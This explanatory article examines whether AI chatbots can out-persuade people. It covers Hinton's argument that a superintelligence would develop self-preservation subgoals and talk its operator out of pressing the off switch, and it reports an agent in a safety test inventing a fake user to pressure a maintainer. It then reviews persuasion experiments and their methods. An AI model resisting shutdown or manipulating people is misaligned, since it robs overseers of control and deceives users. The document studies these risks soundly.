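# AI Persuasion and Independent Thinking: How to Test the Claim That Chatbots Will Convince Us

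## The warning, and what would have to be true for it to hold

AI persuasion means changing what people believe, prefer or do through text or speech that an AI system produces. The best-known warning about it comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the kind of software that learns from examples and underlies today's chatbots. In a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS broadcast on October 8, 2023, Scott Pelley asked him what he would tell someone who proposed simply turning off a malevolent system. Hinton answered that such systems would be able to manipulate people, and that they would be "very good at convincing people" because they would have learned from every novel ever written, Machiavelli's books and all the political scheming on record.

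That wording comes from CBS News' transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), and matches the captions on the subtitling site Amara. Hogg's magazine report two days later, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (2023), dropped the word "people" from the quotation but kept the context, which matters more. Hinton was explaining why an off switch might fail, though people have since applied his remark to advertising, elections and homework.

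### What Hinton and Altman predicted

Hinton had made the same point that May, when he left Google so he could speak freely. The News International's *AI would learn to manipulate humans, warns Godfather of AI* reports that he told CNN a machine much smarter than people would be "very good at manipulation because it will have learned that from us" and would find ways to get people to do what it wanted.

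In 2025 he went further. In an interview described in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, he said that anyone who debated such a system would lose, and that studies had already found AI as good as a person at manipulating someone. If both could see the target's Facebook page, he said, the AI was "actually better than a person at manipulating them". TechRadar doesn't name any studies, but this is a claim about existing research, so readers can check it against the experiments on personalization, which means fitting a message to facts about the individual.

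He has kept to the argument in 2026. In September he told CNN that a "kill switch" would not hold up in the long run (The News International, *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI*, 2026). That same week a Republican US senator had tried to rush through a bill letting the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and another Republican had blocked it. In November, at a Toronto lecture series that bears his name, he conceded that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) was closer than he had ever believed (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). His fullest statement on persuasion also appeared that month, in an interview for the PBS program *Firing Line* that a Chinese news site published in translation (观察者网, *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多*, 2026). He said that today's systems were roughly as persuasive as humans and that he expected superintelligence to be far more so.

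In the same month as the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces the post, dated October 25, 2023. Altman did not explain the strange outcomes, as Fox News noted at the time. Hinton expects machines to surpass people in intelligence and become better persuaders as a result, whereas Altman expects the persuasion first, from systems still worse than people at many other things. Such systems would presumably still take orders, so the early danger would come from whoever gave the orders, such as a campaign, a government or a firm with something to sell.

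Two years later, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, Altman said that most people who think about AI safety fear either a villain using AI or an AI that seizes power on purpose. He found it scarier that models might take over by accident. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from the world, he said, it may subtly convince people of something without any intention. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

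In a post on October 19, 2026, also quoted in Tadepalli's article, Elon Musk joined the warning, predicting that "super persuasive super intelligences" would overcome many people, perhaps including himself. Altman and Musk both run companies that build chatbots, so they know the systems from the inside, but warning that their products are irresistible may also help sell them.

### From novels to the off switch

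Put together from these interviews, Hinton's argument has five steps:

1. AI systems learn to persuade from the human writing they take in.
2. This skill grows with general ability, so a system far smarter than people will persuade far better than people.
3. A system with a goal will act to stay switched on.
4. Some person has to hold the off switch, and the system can communicate with that person.
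5. The system will therefore talk that person out of using it.

The first step depends on how a language model works. A language model is an AI system that learns to produce text from a huge body of existing text, and a chatbot is a language model that people can talk to. The model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a passage, after which the training software adjusts the model's connections to make the correct word more likely. To predict well when the passage is a swindler's letter to a doubtful widow, the model must have learned how swindlers answer doubts. Hinton thinks AI learned to manipulate people in this way, because the web is full of people manipulating one another.

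Hinton also holds that nobody can predict words really well without understanding them, but others disagree. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, complained that CBS had not considered what someone with a different view might think of its guest. The warning about persuasion can hold whether or not a system understands what it says.

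A more awkward gap in this step is that books and web pages preserve what persuaders wrote, but much less often whether it worked. In novels the schemer's victims give way only because the novelist decided they would. A model that learned from text alone might therefore imitate persuasive prose very well but be only average at persuading people. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text, could close the gap. In one widespread form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. Those ratings carry information about how readers react, which books and web pages rarely record. Hinton complained about this method in Toronto, saying that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals people intended. A developer could also reward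 a model directly for changing minds.

Step two is an extrapolation, and Cowen's remark bears on it. Skill at chess has no obvious limit short of perfect play, but persuasion also depends on the listener, who may have settled the question long ago, distrust the speaker, or not be paying attention. If human stubbornness sets the limit, a system could be much cleverer than the best human advocate and only slightly more convincing. Altman, who like Cowen offered no data, answered this kind of confidence with a line someone had once given him: "Never ever let yourself believe that propaganda doesn't work on you." On this view, propagandists just haven't yet found the message that would work on a person who seems immune.

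Hinton thinks an AI system would resist being turned off because it will set itself subgoals, intermediate aims that help with whatever task people have given it. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he told a conference in August 2025 that he expects any smart system to quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. A system can't finish its task if it is off, so it could resist being turned off without fearing death. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes his example of an agent told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that getting rid of people was the best way, while a really smart one would see that the people who gave the order wanted a better world to live in. But Hinton thinks even a benevolent superintelligence would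 often take control away from people, because that is how things get done.

On *Firing Line*, Hinton argued that the off switch obviously can't be in the hands of an AI, so a human must hold it, and a superintelligent system would explain to that human, extremely persuasively, why pressing it would be a mistake. Forbidding the operator to converse with the system might not prevent this, because the operator has to know something about what the system is doing to judge when to press the switch, and much of that knowledge would come from the system.

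Hinton usually supports this with the broader observation that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In Toronto he compared human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. But he also gave the best counterexample at the 2025 conference, where he said that a baby controls its mother because she cares about it. If that is right, intelligence alone does not decide who controls whom, and his warning depends heavily on the claim about subgoals.

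The conclusion also depends on how many people the system has to persuade. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of persuading each of five operators. If any one of them can shut it down alone, it has to persuade all five, and its chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If a shutdown requires all five, it has to persuade only one, and its chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. These calculations treat the five decisions as independent, which understates the risk in the first case, since an argument that persuades one engineer may well persuade another. Even so, the same persuasive skill is much more dangerous when a shutdown requires all five operators.

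### Persuasion, manipulation and deference

In his *60 Minutes* answer, Hinton went from "manipulate" to "convincing" in consecutive sentences, as though they were the same thing. Persuasion is the broader term. It means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Rational persuasion does this with reasons the person can inspect, while manipulation deceives people or gets around their reasoning. Sometimes people change a belief through deference, which means accepting a claim because a source says so, without weighing the evidence themselves.

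Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to replace his fifteen-year-old boiler, and then orders a new one. The chatbot has persuaded him rationally if it set out his gas bills, the price of a new boiler and the number of years before the savings cover the cost, and he went over the sums before ordering. It has manipulated him if it falsely told him that boilers of his make have been poisoning families with carbon monoxide, and he ordered out of fear. He has deferred to it if it just said yes and he ordered without asking why, because the chatbot is usually right. A researcher who recorded only the purchase could not tell these three cases apart.

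Manipulation for a good purpose is still manipulation. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* takes an example from Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, getting people to drop bad habits or eat better, and presents it as manipulation put to good use. By the definitions used here, whether it is manipulation depends on the means. A chatbot that gives true reasons for eating vegetables is persuading, but one that invents a diagnosis is manipulating, even if the person's diet improves.

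Another worry, easily confused with Hinton's, is that people will defer to chatbots, taking their answers as fact and no longer judging for themselves. This could happen even with a chatbot that has no particular skill at persuasion and aims only to answer the question. Altman gave a reason to take this worry seriously when he told Cowen that users consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, even when its errors were a much bigger problem than they later became. He found this odd and attributed it to how the products make money. In his account, a search engine funded by advertisements benefits when its own results fall short, whereas users feel that a chatbot they pay for is at least trying to give them the best answer. People can trust a product in general without believing everything it produces, so his observation shows only that the conditions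 for deference exist.

Hinton has touched on this worry too, though less directly. In 2023 he told the *New York Times* that many people would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Such people might rely on a chatbot, or they might stop believing anything, which is nearly the opposite problem. A Chinese write-up of an interview he gave in October 2026, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), lists among its main points that students who rely too much on AI for answers lose the ability to judge and reason independently. This is the compiler's summary and may not match exactly what Hinton said.

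Deference might threaten epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form and revise beliefs by their own judgment. This includes judgment about whom to trust, since nobody verifies everything. A patient who carefully chooses a good doctor and then takes her word has exercised judgment. Philosophers disagree about when this kind of reliance becomes a loss of autonomy.

### Six claims to test

Researchers can study existing AI systems, but they cannot test whether a superintelligence could persuade the person who controls its off switch not to use it. For research on existing systems, the two worries can be divided into six claims.

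1. AI changes minds in conversation. People who have talked with a chatbot end up with different opinions from comparable people who have not.
2. It does so better than people do. Much depends on which people, since a passer-by sets a lower bar than a professional canvasser or a champion debater.
3. It does so outside experiments. Volunteers in a study have agreed to give the chatbot their attention, while a voter at home can close the window. Tadepalli thinks this difference is decisive.
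4. It does so without being told to. The firm or campaign that operates a chatbot can direct it through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see. A chatbot that pushes a view only on such instructions is somebody's tool.
5. People stop checking. They accept answers that are wrong, in cases where they could have found this out.
6. Their reasoning weakens. After months of leaning on a chatbot they think less well when it isn't there.

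The warnings depend on different conditions in this list. Hinton's off-switch argument requires AI to be much more persuasive than people, and to persuade without being prompted to. There is at least anecdotal evidence for the second condition. In Toronto, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described a safety test in which an AI agent invented a fake user to pressure a software maintainer. Hinton's argument depends much less on whether chatbots sway the general public, because the AI would have to persuade whoever controls the switch, and that person's job is to pay attention.

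Altman's accidental takeover requires almost the opposite. The model could be less persuasive than a decent human canvasser, provided that it leaned the same way in every conversation and people used it in everyday life. In October 2025 he put ChatGPT's weekly users at a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. A slant that changed one mind in a thousand among them would change 800,000, and few of those people would notice any persuasion. The claims about checking and reasoning could both hold even for a chatbot that loses every debate, and a finding that people are hard to persuade about politics would do little to refute them.

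## How to measure whether a conversation with an AI changed someone's mind

Most of the evidence on whether AI changes minds comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit people, usually online and for pay, assign each of them a conversation, and question them before and after it. A simpler method is to ask chatbot users how much their views changed. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Talk2AI*, where 770 Italian adults talked with a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation and then rated their own change of opinion. The study produced a rich collection of conversations, but the ratings may be inaccurate because people often misremember what they used to think. And since no participants talked about a neutral topic instead, there is no way to tell how much of the change came from the chatbot.

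### From the choice of issue to the follow-up

Researchers first choose an issue, and their choice affects the result. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, chose universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, partly because few Americans have a settled opinion about it. A study of abortion would probably find smaller effects. Many studies therefore spread participants across several issues.

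Participants then give their opinions before the conversation, typically on a scale from 0 to 100 or by choosing one of five or seven grades of agreement. This lets a study measure how much each person changes, which takes many fewer participants than comparing only final opinions, because people differ from one another far more than a short conversation changes any of them. However, the first questions may themselves influence the final answers, by getting people to think about the topic or making them want to look consistent.

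Next, software randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which the AI will try to persuade, or a control group, which it won't. With enough people, the two groups will be nearly alike in age, politics, stubbornness and other traits, including ones nobody measured. Without this step, researchers would be comparing people who like discussing politics with chatbots to people who don't.

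The treatment group talks with a chatbot whose system prompt tells it which view to argue for. The control group often talks with the same chatbot about something neutral, as in the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Both groups then spend their time typing to a machine, so any difference between them must come from what the chatbot argued. A control group with no chat at all answers a more practical question, namely whether offering people the chatbot does any good. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) describes a trial of this kind. Its control group read a neutral text, while other participants got expert-written patient material, a single AI message or a chatbot. The expert material matters because a clinic would otherwise hand out something like it. (In one large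 British study, which Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes, conversations beat single written messages by 41% to 52%.)

After the conversation, everyone answers the questions again. Questions about attitudes, such as support for a policy, are easy to ask and can detect small shifts. A stated intention to vote or to see a doctor is closer to what people care about, but people often don't act on their intentions. Actions are the best evidence of influence, but they are harder to measure and may also depend on practical details, such as the length of a sign-up form.

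Researchers must also decide whose answers to count. People who already agree with the chatbot have little room to move toward it, so including them lowers the average change. Studies that count only people who initially disagreed find larger changes, and are the right ones for judging whether AI can win people over. The average for everybody is more useful to a campaign that can't choose its audience.

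Finally, the researchers subtract the control group's change from the treatment group's. If they have the money, they question everyone again weeks or months later. In some comparisons of AI with human persuaders, researchers did this after five to ten months.

### An invented example

Suppose a city wants to charge drivers for entering its center, and a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot can persuade residents to support the charge. She recruits 2,000 residents, who rate their support from 0 to 100. Half then talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge, and the other half talk with the same chatbot about houseplants. All the figures in this example are made up.

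| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked about the charge | 40 | 49 | +9 |
| Talked about houseplants | 40 | 41 | +1 |

The persuasive effect is 9 − 1 = 8 percentage points. The houseplant group moved by one point without hearing any argument, perhaps because the first questionnaire had got people thinking, so we shouldn't attribute that point to the chatbot.

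To compare this 8-point effect with one from a study that used a seven-point scale, the researcher divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions are spread. If the standard deviation before the conversation was 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations. She should also report how much the estimate could vary by chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the effect is 20 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.9, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6.2 to 9.8 points.

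An average of 8 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved 80 points. Some groups may also have moved more than others. If 60% of the residents began as opponents and moved 10 points, while the rest moved 5, the overall average is still 8, but a report on opponents alone would give 10.

Percentage points can also refer to the share of people who say yes, which may move much more than the average rating. In a study by Velez and colleagues, one ordinary persuasive chat about basic income shifted the average rating by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is about 12% of the scale's range. But on a yes-or-no version of one question, support shifted by 21 percentage points, presumably because many people were near the dividing line.

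### Conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) made this method famous with a hard case, belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covered only people who rated their statement above 50. In the first experiment, 60% of them had three rounds of conversation with the model, which had seen their reasons and tried to refute them, while 40% had a similar conversation about a neutral topic. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

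Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In a second experiment with a slightly different procedure, the difference was 12.3 points. News reports usually said that belief fell by 20%, which is a relative figure. Someone who goes from 80 to 64 has dropped 16 points, or 20% of the starting value. The figure does not mean that a fifth of the believers gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

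The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant rebound. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of these people had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

Some of the article's published values later proved hard to reproduce, according to *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan's notice for the journal's publisher. The researchers investigated and told *Science* that the manuscript and the analysis had applied different screening criteria. They say the findings hold up in a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 748 participants in the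 first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and still shows a fall in belief of about 20% that persists after two months. The more exact figures above come from the 2024 version, so their decimals are less reliable than the approximate size of the effect.

By then other teams had run similar trials. In November 2026 Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg released the first report of the AI Trials Observatory, a review of randomized trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. They plan to update the review as new trials appear. Velez and colleagues cite its pooled result that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

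An effect of 0.45 standard deviations is well below the 1.15 and 0.79 that Costello and colleagues reported for their two experiments. Part of the gap may come from a narrow spread of scores in the original sample, which makes the same change in points a larger standardized effect. Dividing 16.8 points by 1.15 gives a standard deviation of under 15 points, which is small for a 100-point scale but expected when everyone starts above 50. Early studies also tend to find larger effects than later ones. Someone planning a new trial would be safer expecting 0.45, though that figure applies to conspiracy theories and may be a poor guide to elections.

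### Elections in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during the 2024 American presidential campaign and the 2025 Canadian and Polish campaigns. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

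In the American experiment, with about 2,300 participants, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. One plausible reason for the difference is that nearly every American had formed a view of Trump years earlier, so a chatbot had little to add.

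The effect on Trump voters was about four times what earlier research had found for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 American campaigns. But those studies had different participants in different years, and nobody randomly assigned people from the same group to an advertisement or a chat. An advertisement may also last 30 seconds, while a chat takes several minutes of reading and typing. A campaign can conclude from the comparison that a chat is stronger than an advertisement once a voter has agreed to have one, but cannot use it to estimate how many voters would agree.

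These effects also faded, with roughly a third of the shift remaining more than a month later, according to a summary of the article on Fabio Giglietto's research site. The conspiracy study found no such fading over two months. Perhaps voters keep hearing the other side during a campaign, while few people later hear new arguments for the conspiracy theory they believed.

### Petitions and donations

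Even a lasting change in a rating may never lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether participants signed real petitions. In two experiments, the researchers assigned each of 14,779 British adults one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament, the treatment of mother pigs or a change in the voting system. A chatbot then tried to get some of them to sign, under instructions not to reveal this aim, while the control group chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website, agreed to receive emails from the organization and pressed the button.

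In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, people who had talked with the persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. In the second, which had 9,950 responses and used newer models and different persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. Donations also rose slightly, by about 8 pence on average in the first experiment. The researchers also let people click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the cause. The treatment group made 2.3 more clicks, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when a single petition about child poverty was excluded.

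Changes in attitude were a poor guide to which versions of the chatbot would get people to act. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. There was almost no correlation between how much a version raised support for a petition and how many signatures it gained (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none at all). Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, and neither result was statistically significant. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, yet it gained the fewest extra signatures of the eight, at 16.2 points.

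A correlation across so few versions is very uncertain. With 15 versions and a correlation of 0.05, the usual formula gives a range of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the true value, and the range is wider still for the eight strategies. Signing also varied little between strategies, which makes any link with attitudes harder to see. These results are too uncertain to show that attitudes and actions are unrelated, but they do make it unwise to assume that the chatbot that changes the most minds in a survey would also get the most people to act.

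Hackenburg and colleagues suggest an explanation from campaign research, which distinguishes persuading opponents from mobilizing supporters. In their data, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Someone who has long felt sorry for pigs needs only a prompt to sign, not new facts about them. A study restricted to initial opponents, a sensible design for measuring attitudes, would miss most of the extra signatures.

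### How these studies can mislead

Participants may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Giving the control group a neutral chat does not remove this problem, because only the treatment group can see which way the chatbot is pushing. Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues did notice the persuasion, rating the openly persuasive chat 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than the neutral one. If politeness explained the results, answers would change on the question discussed and on little else, and the change would disappear by the time participants had largely forgotten the chat.

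Follow-ups and real actions help check whether participants are only reporting a change of mind to please the researchers. A participant may say she supports a petition to be agreeable, but she is less likely to give a campaign group her email address for that reason. Another check is to tell participants that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. If they were only trying to please, the warning should increase the measured effect, because they would know what was expected of them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a warning instead cut persuasion by about 46%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports that disclosing the intent to persuade reduces persuasion. These results don't rule out a desire to please, since people who read a warning may conclude that the researchers want them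 to resist.

People in the conspiracy study may also have simply given the respectable answer. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) makes that less likely. Chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them, and belief rose or fell substantially depending on which side the chatbot took.

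Paying participants for their attention is a harder problem, because its effect may not show up in the data. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour and removed people who failed an attention check, which makes the measurements cleaner but the participants less like someone glancing at a phone on the bus. As a partial check, Costello and colleagues repeated their study through a survey company whose respondents are relatively inattentive, and belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 11 points. But even these respondents had a conversation because the study assigned them one. Simon considers persuasion the easy part and getting people's attention the difficult one. Only a field experiment, a randomized study of people going about their ordinary activity, can test this. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot work arguments into people's everyday use of it for eight weeks, the effect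 was about a tenth of that of a single assigned chat.

Some participants may also have had no real opinion to change. Someone who has never thought about a road charge might answer 50, hear four good arguments, answer 65, and forget the issue within days. Such opinions show up as clusters of answers near the midpoint, large swings in the control group, and effects that vanish at follow-up. Researchers can address this by measuring how much people care about the issue and looking at those who care most. Among people who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world, the chatbot still reduced belief by 5.8 points, though this estimate is rough and the true effect could be as low as 0.3. Belief in fraud at the 2020 American election, which is unlikely to be a casual opinion, fell by 10.6 points. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*,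 studied 1,802 Republicans who believed in such fraud and found the largest falls among those who had believed in it most firmly. That last result needs caution, because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down, and extreme answers tend to drift toward the middle when researchers repeat a question. Researchers can measure that drift with a control group.

Dropout can bias even a well-randomized study. If people who dislike the chatbot's argument close the window, those who remain in the treatment group will be more receptive to it, and the comparison is no longer fair. A difference between the groups in how many people leave, or in which kinds of people do, is a warning sign. In the petition experiments, 4.0% and 2.9% of participants left after assignment, with no evidence that the rate depended on which model or strategy they were assigned. Orchinik and Rand ran three such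 tests and found one borderline case, in which a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. When they repeated the analysis without the participants concerned, the result barely changed.

Losing only a few people also limits how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 people who discussed the road charge in the invented example had left. If the chatbot would have had no effect on them, the effect across the full thousand would be 0.96 × 8, or 7.7 points. If each of them would have swung 50 points against the charge, it would be 0.96 × 8 − 0.04 × 50, or 5.7 points. The same calculation would not usefully narrow a persuasion estimate from *Talk2AI*, where Carrillo and colleagues began with 2,644 registered users and kept 770. The effect across all the registered users could be almost anything, depending on how the missing 71% would have responded.

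## Comparing AI with human persuaders

Comparing a chatbot with a neutral control group measures how far the chatbot moves people, but not whether a person could have moved them further. To test that, researchers assign some participants to a human persuader who argues for the same position, then subtract the human's effect from the chatbot's. This difference depends as much on the human as on the AI, so researchers can make AI look more persuasive than people by recruiting unpersuasive ones.

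The cheapest human persuaders to recruit are crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. A crowd worker on a flat fee who has to argue for a later retirement age may know little about pensions and has no particular reason to try. A bonus gives her a reason but doesn't teach her about pensions. Professional canvassers persuade strangers for a living, but mostly in person. Champion debaters can assemble evidence quickly, but they usually argue before judges, who decide which side argued better and needn't change their own opinions. Most of these experiments require changing a stranger's opinion by typing to them for 15 minutes, and very few people do that for a living.

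Researchers can also compare AI with existing persuasive material made by professionals. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared recent models with standard campaign advertisements within a single project, instead of taking the advertisements' effects from older studies, and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative. But an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections, so this kind of test compares two formats, conversation and broadcast, as well as AI and human persuaders.

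### Comparisons from 2024 and 2025

In an early test by Anthropic in 2024, Durmus and colleagues compared arguments written by its Claude 3 models with arguments written by people. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a review for the research group Forethought, describes the result as rough parity. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that how the researchers instructed the model mattered a good deal. OpenAI had contractors rate its models' arguments against posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile. However, the contractors judged the quality of the arguments, and an argument can impress a rater without changing anyone's mind.

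In 2025 Salvi and colleagues moved to live debates, with 900 participants and human opponents recruited online. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports that GPT-4, when it had personal information about the other debater, had a success rate of 64.4% and 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without such information. These are the same result in two forms, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%. When one debate with GPT-4 is compared with one debate with a human, and one persuader did better, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time, which is different from GPT-4 converting 64% of the people it debated.

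Schoenegger and colleagues, also in 2025, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders try to steer people taking a quiz toward a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The humans were offered a bonus, but Claude succeeded more often, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong.

AI seemed more persuasive than humans in these two experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled them with five other studies and found no significant average difference. Across 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants, AI's lead was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

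This result does not show that AI and people are equally persuasive. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old in 2025, and seven compared single messages rather than conversations. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the variation to real differences between the studies, so the average is hard to apply to any particular case.

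They then analysed the model, the format and the topic together, and found that AI did about half a standard deviation better in conversation than in single messages. But they estimated six quantities from only 12 results, so the calculation could easily have fitted chance patterns in the data, as they warn. The GPT-3 models also came out ahead of the GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

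*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison so far. The team, from Oxford, two other universities and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI), ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The paper first appeared in June 2026 and was later revised as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

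The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, raise the state pension age or return the Parthenon Marbles. Software paired each participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral control chatbot. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. Each typed conversation ran for up to ten turns, and the typical persuasive one lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were well-known commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information because earlier work had found that this changed attitudes most. The effects below are in points on a 0–100 scale.

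The team made an unusual effort to find strong human opponents. Before the first experiment, they ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations, then invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for. The canvassers came from a British firm and had each held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

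| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation and rewards | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | No preparation; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues; £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
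| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, eight paid hours of research; the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about a point and a half, so AI's advantage is clear in every row, but the order of the three expert groups is uncertain. AI's lead over random laypeople was nearly twice its lead over the debaters, so testing only laypeople would have made its advantage look much larger.

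Averages can hide a few gifted individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 4 points below the AI's. The method pulls each person's score toward their group's average, which is sensible when each person has held only 8 to 25 conversations but could hide an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, three people scored above the AI by more than chance would usually allow, but about 16 would have done so if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

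The human persuaders also differed surprisingly little from one another. Within a group, the standard deviation of their estimated true effects was only about 0.7 points. Either talent matters less in persuasion than people suppose, or a short typed chat gives persuaders little chance to use it. The second explanation seems more likely, because much of what makes a canvasser good, such as noticing that someone is about to walk off, doesn't help in a typed chat.

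AI's lead was largest among people who started out disagreeing. It was 8.7 points for those a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinions and 3.7 points for those three quarters of the way up, partly because the latter had less room to move. In the first two experiments, participants talking with humans dropped out slightly more often than those talking with AI. AI was still more persuasive when the researchers made worst-case assumptions about the people who left.

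### Coaching the debaters

Chess players improved by studying the programs that beat them, and perhaps debaters could too. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their old conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

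The debaters took the lesson to heart. They wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points within that experiment. The comparable lead over the uncoached debaters in the first experiment was 6.0. (The 4.6 in the table is lower because it uses an average of the AI's results across three experiments.)

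Eight hours of training is very little compared with the years these debaters had spent learning to debate. Longer training might have achieved more, but it would not have made them type several times faster.

### Slowing the AI down

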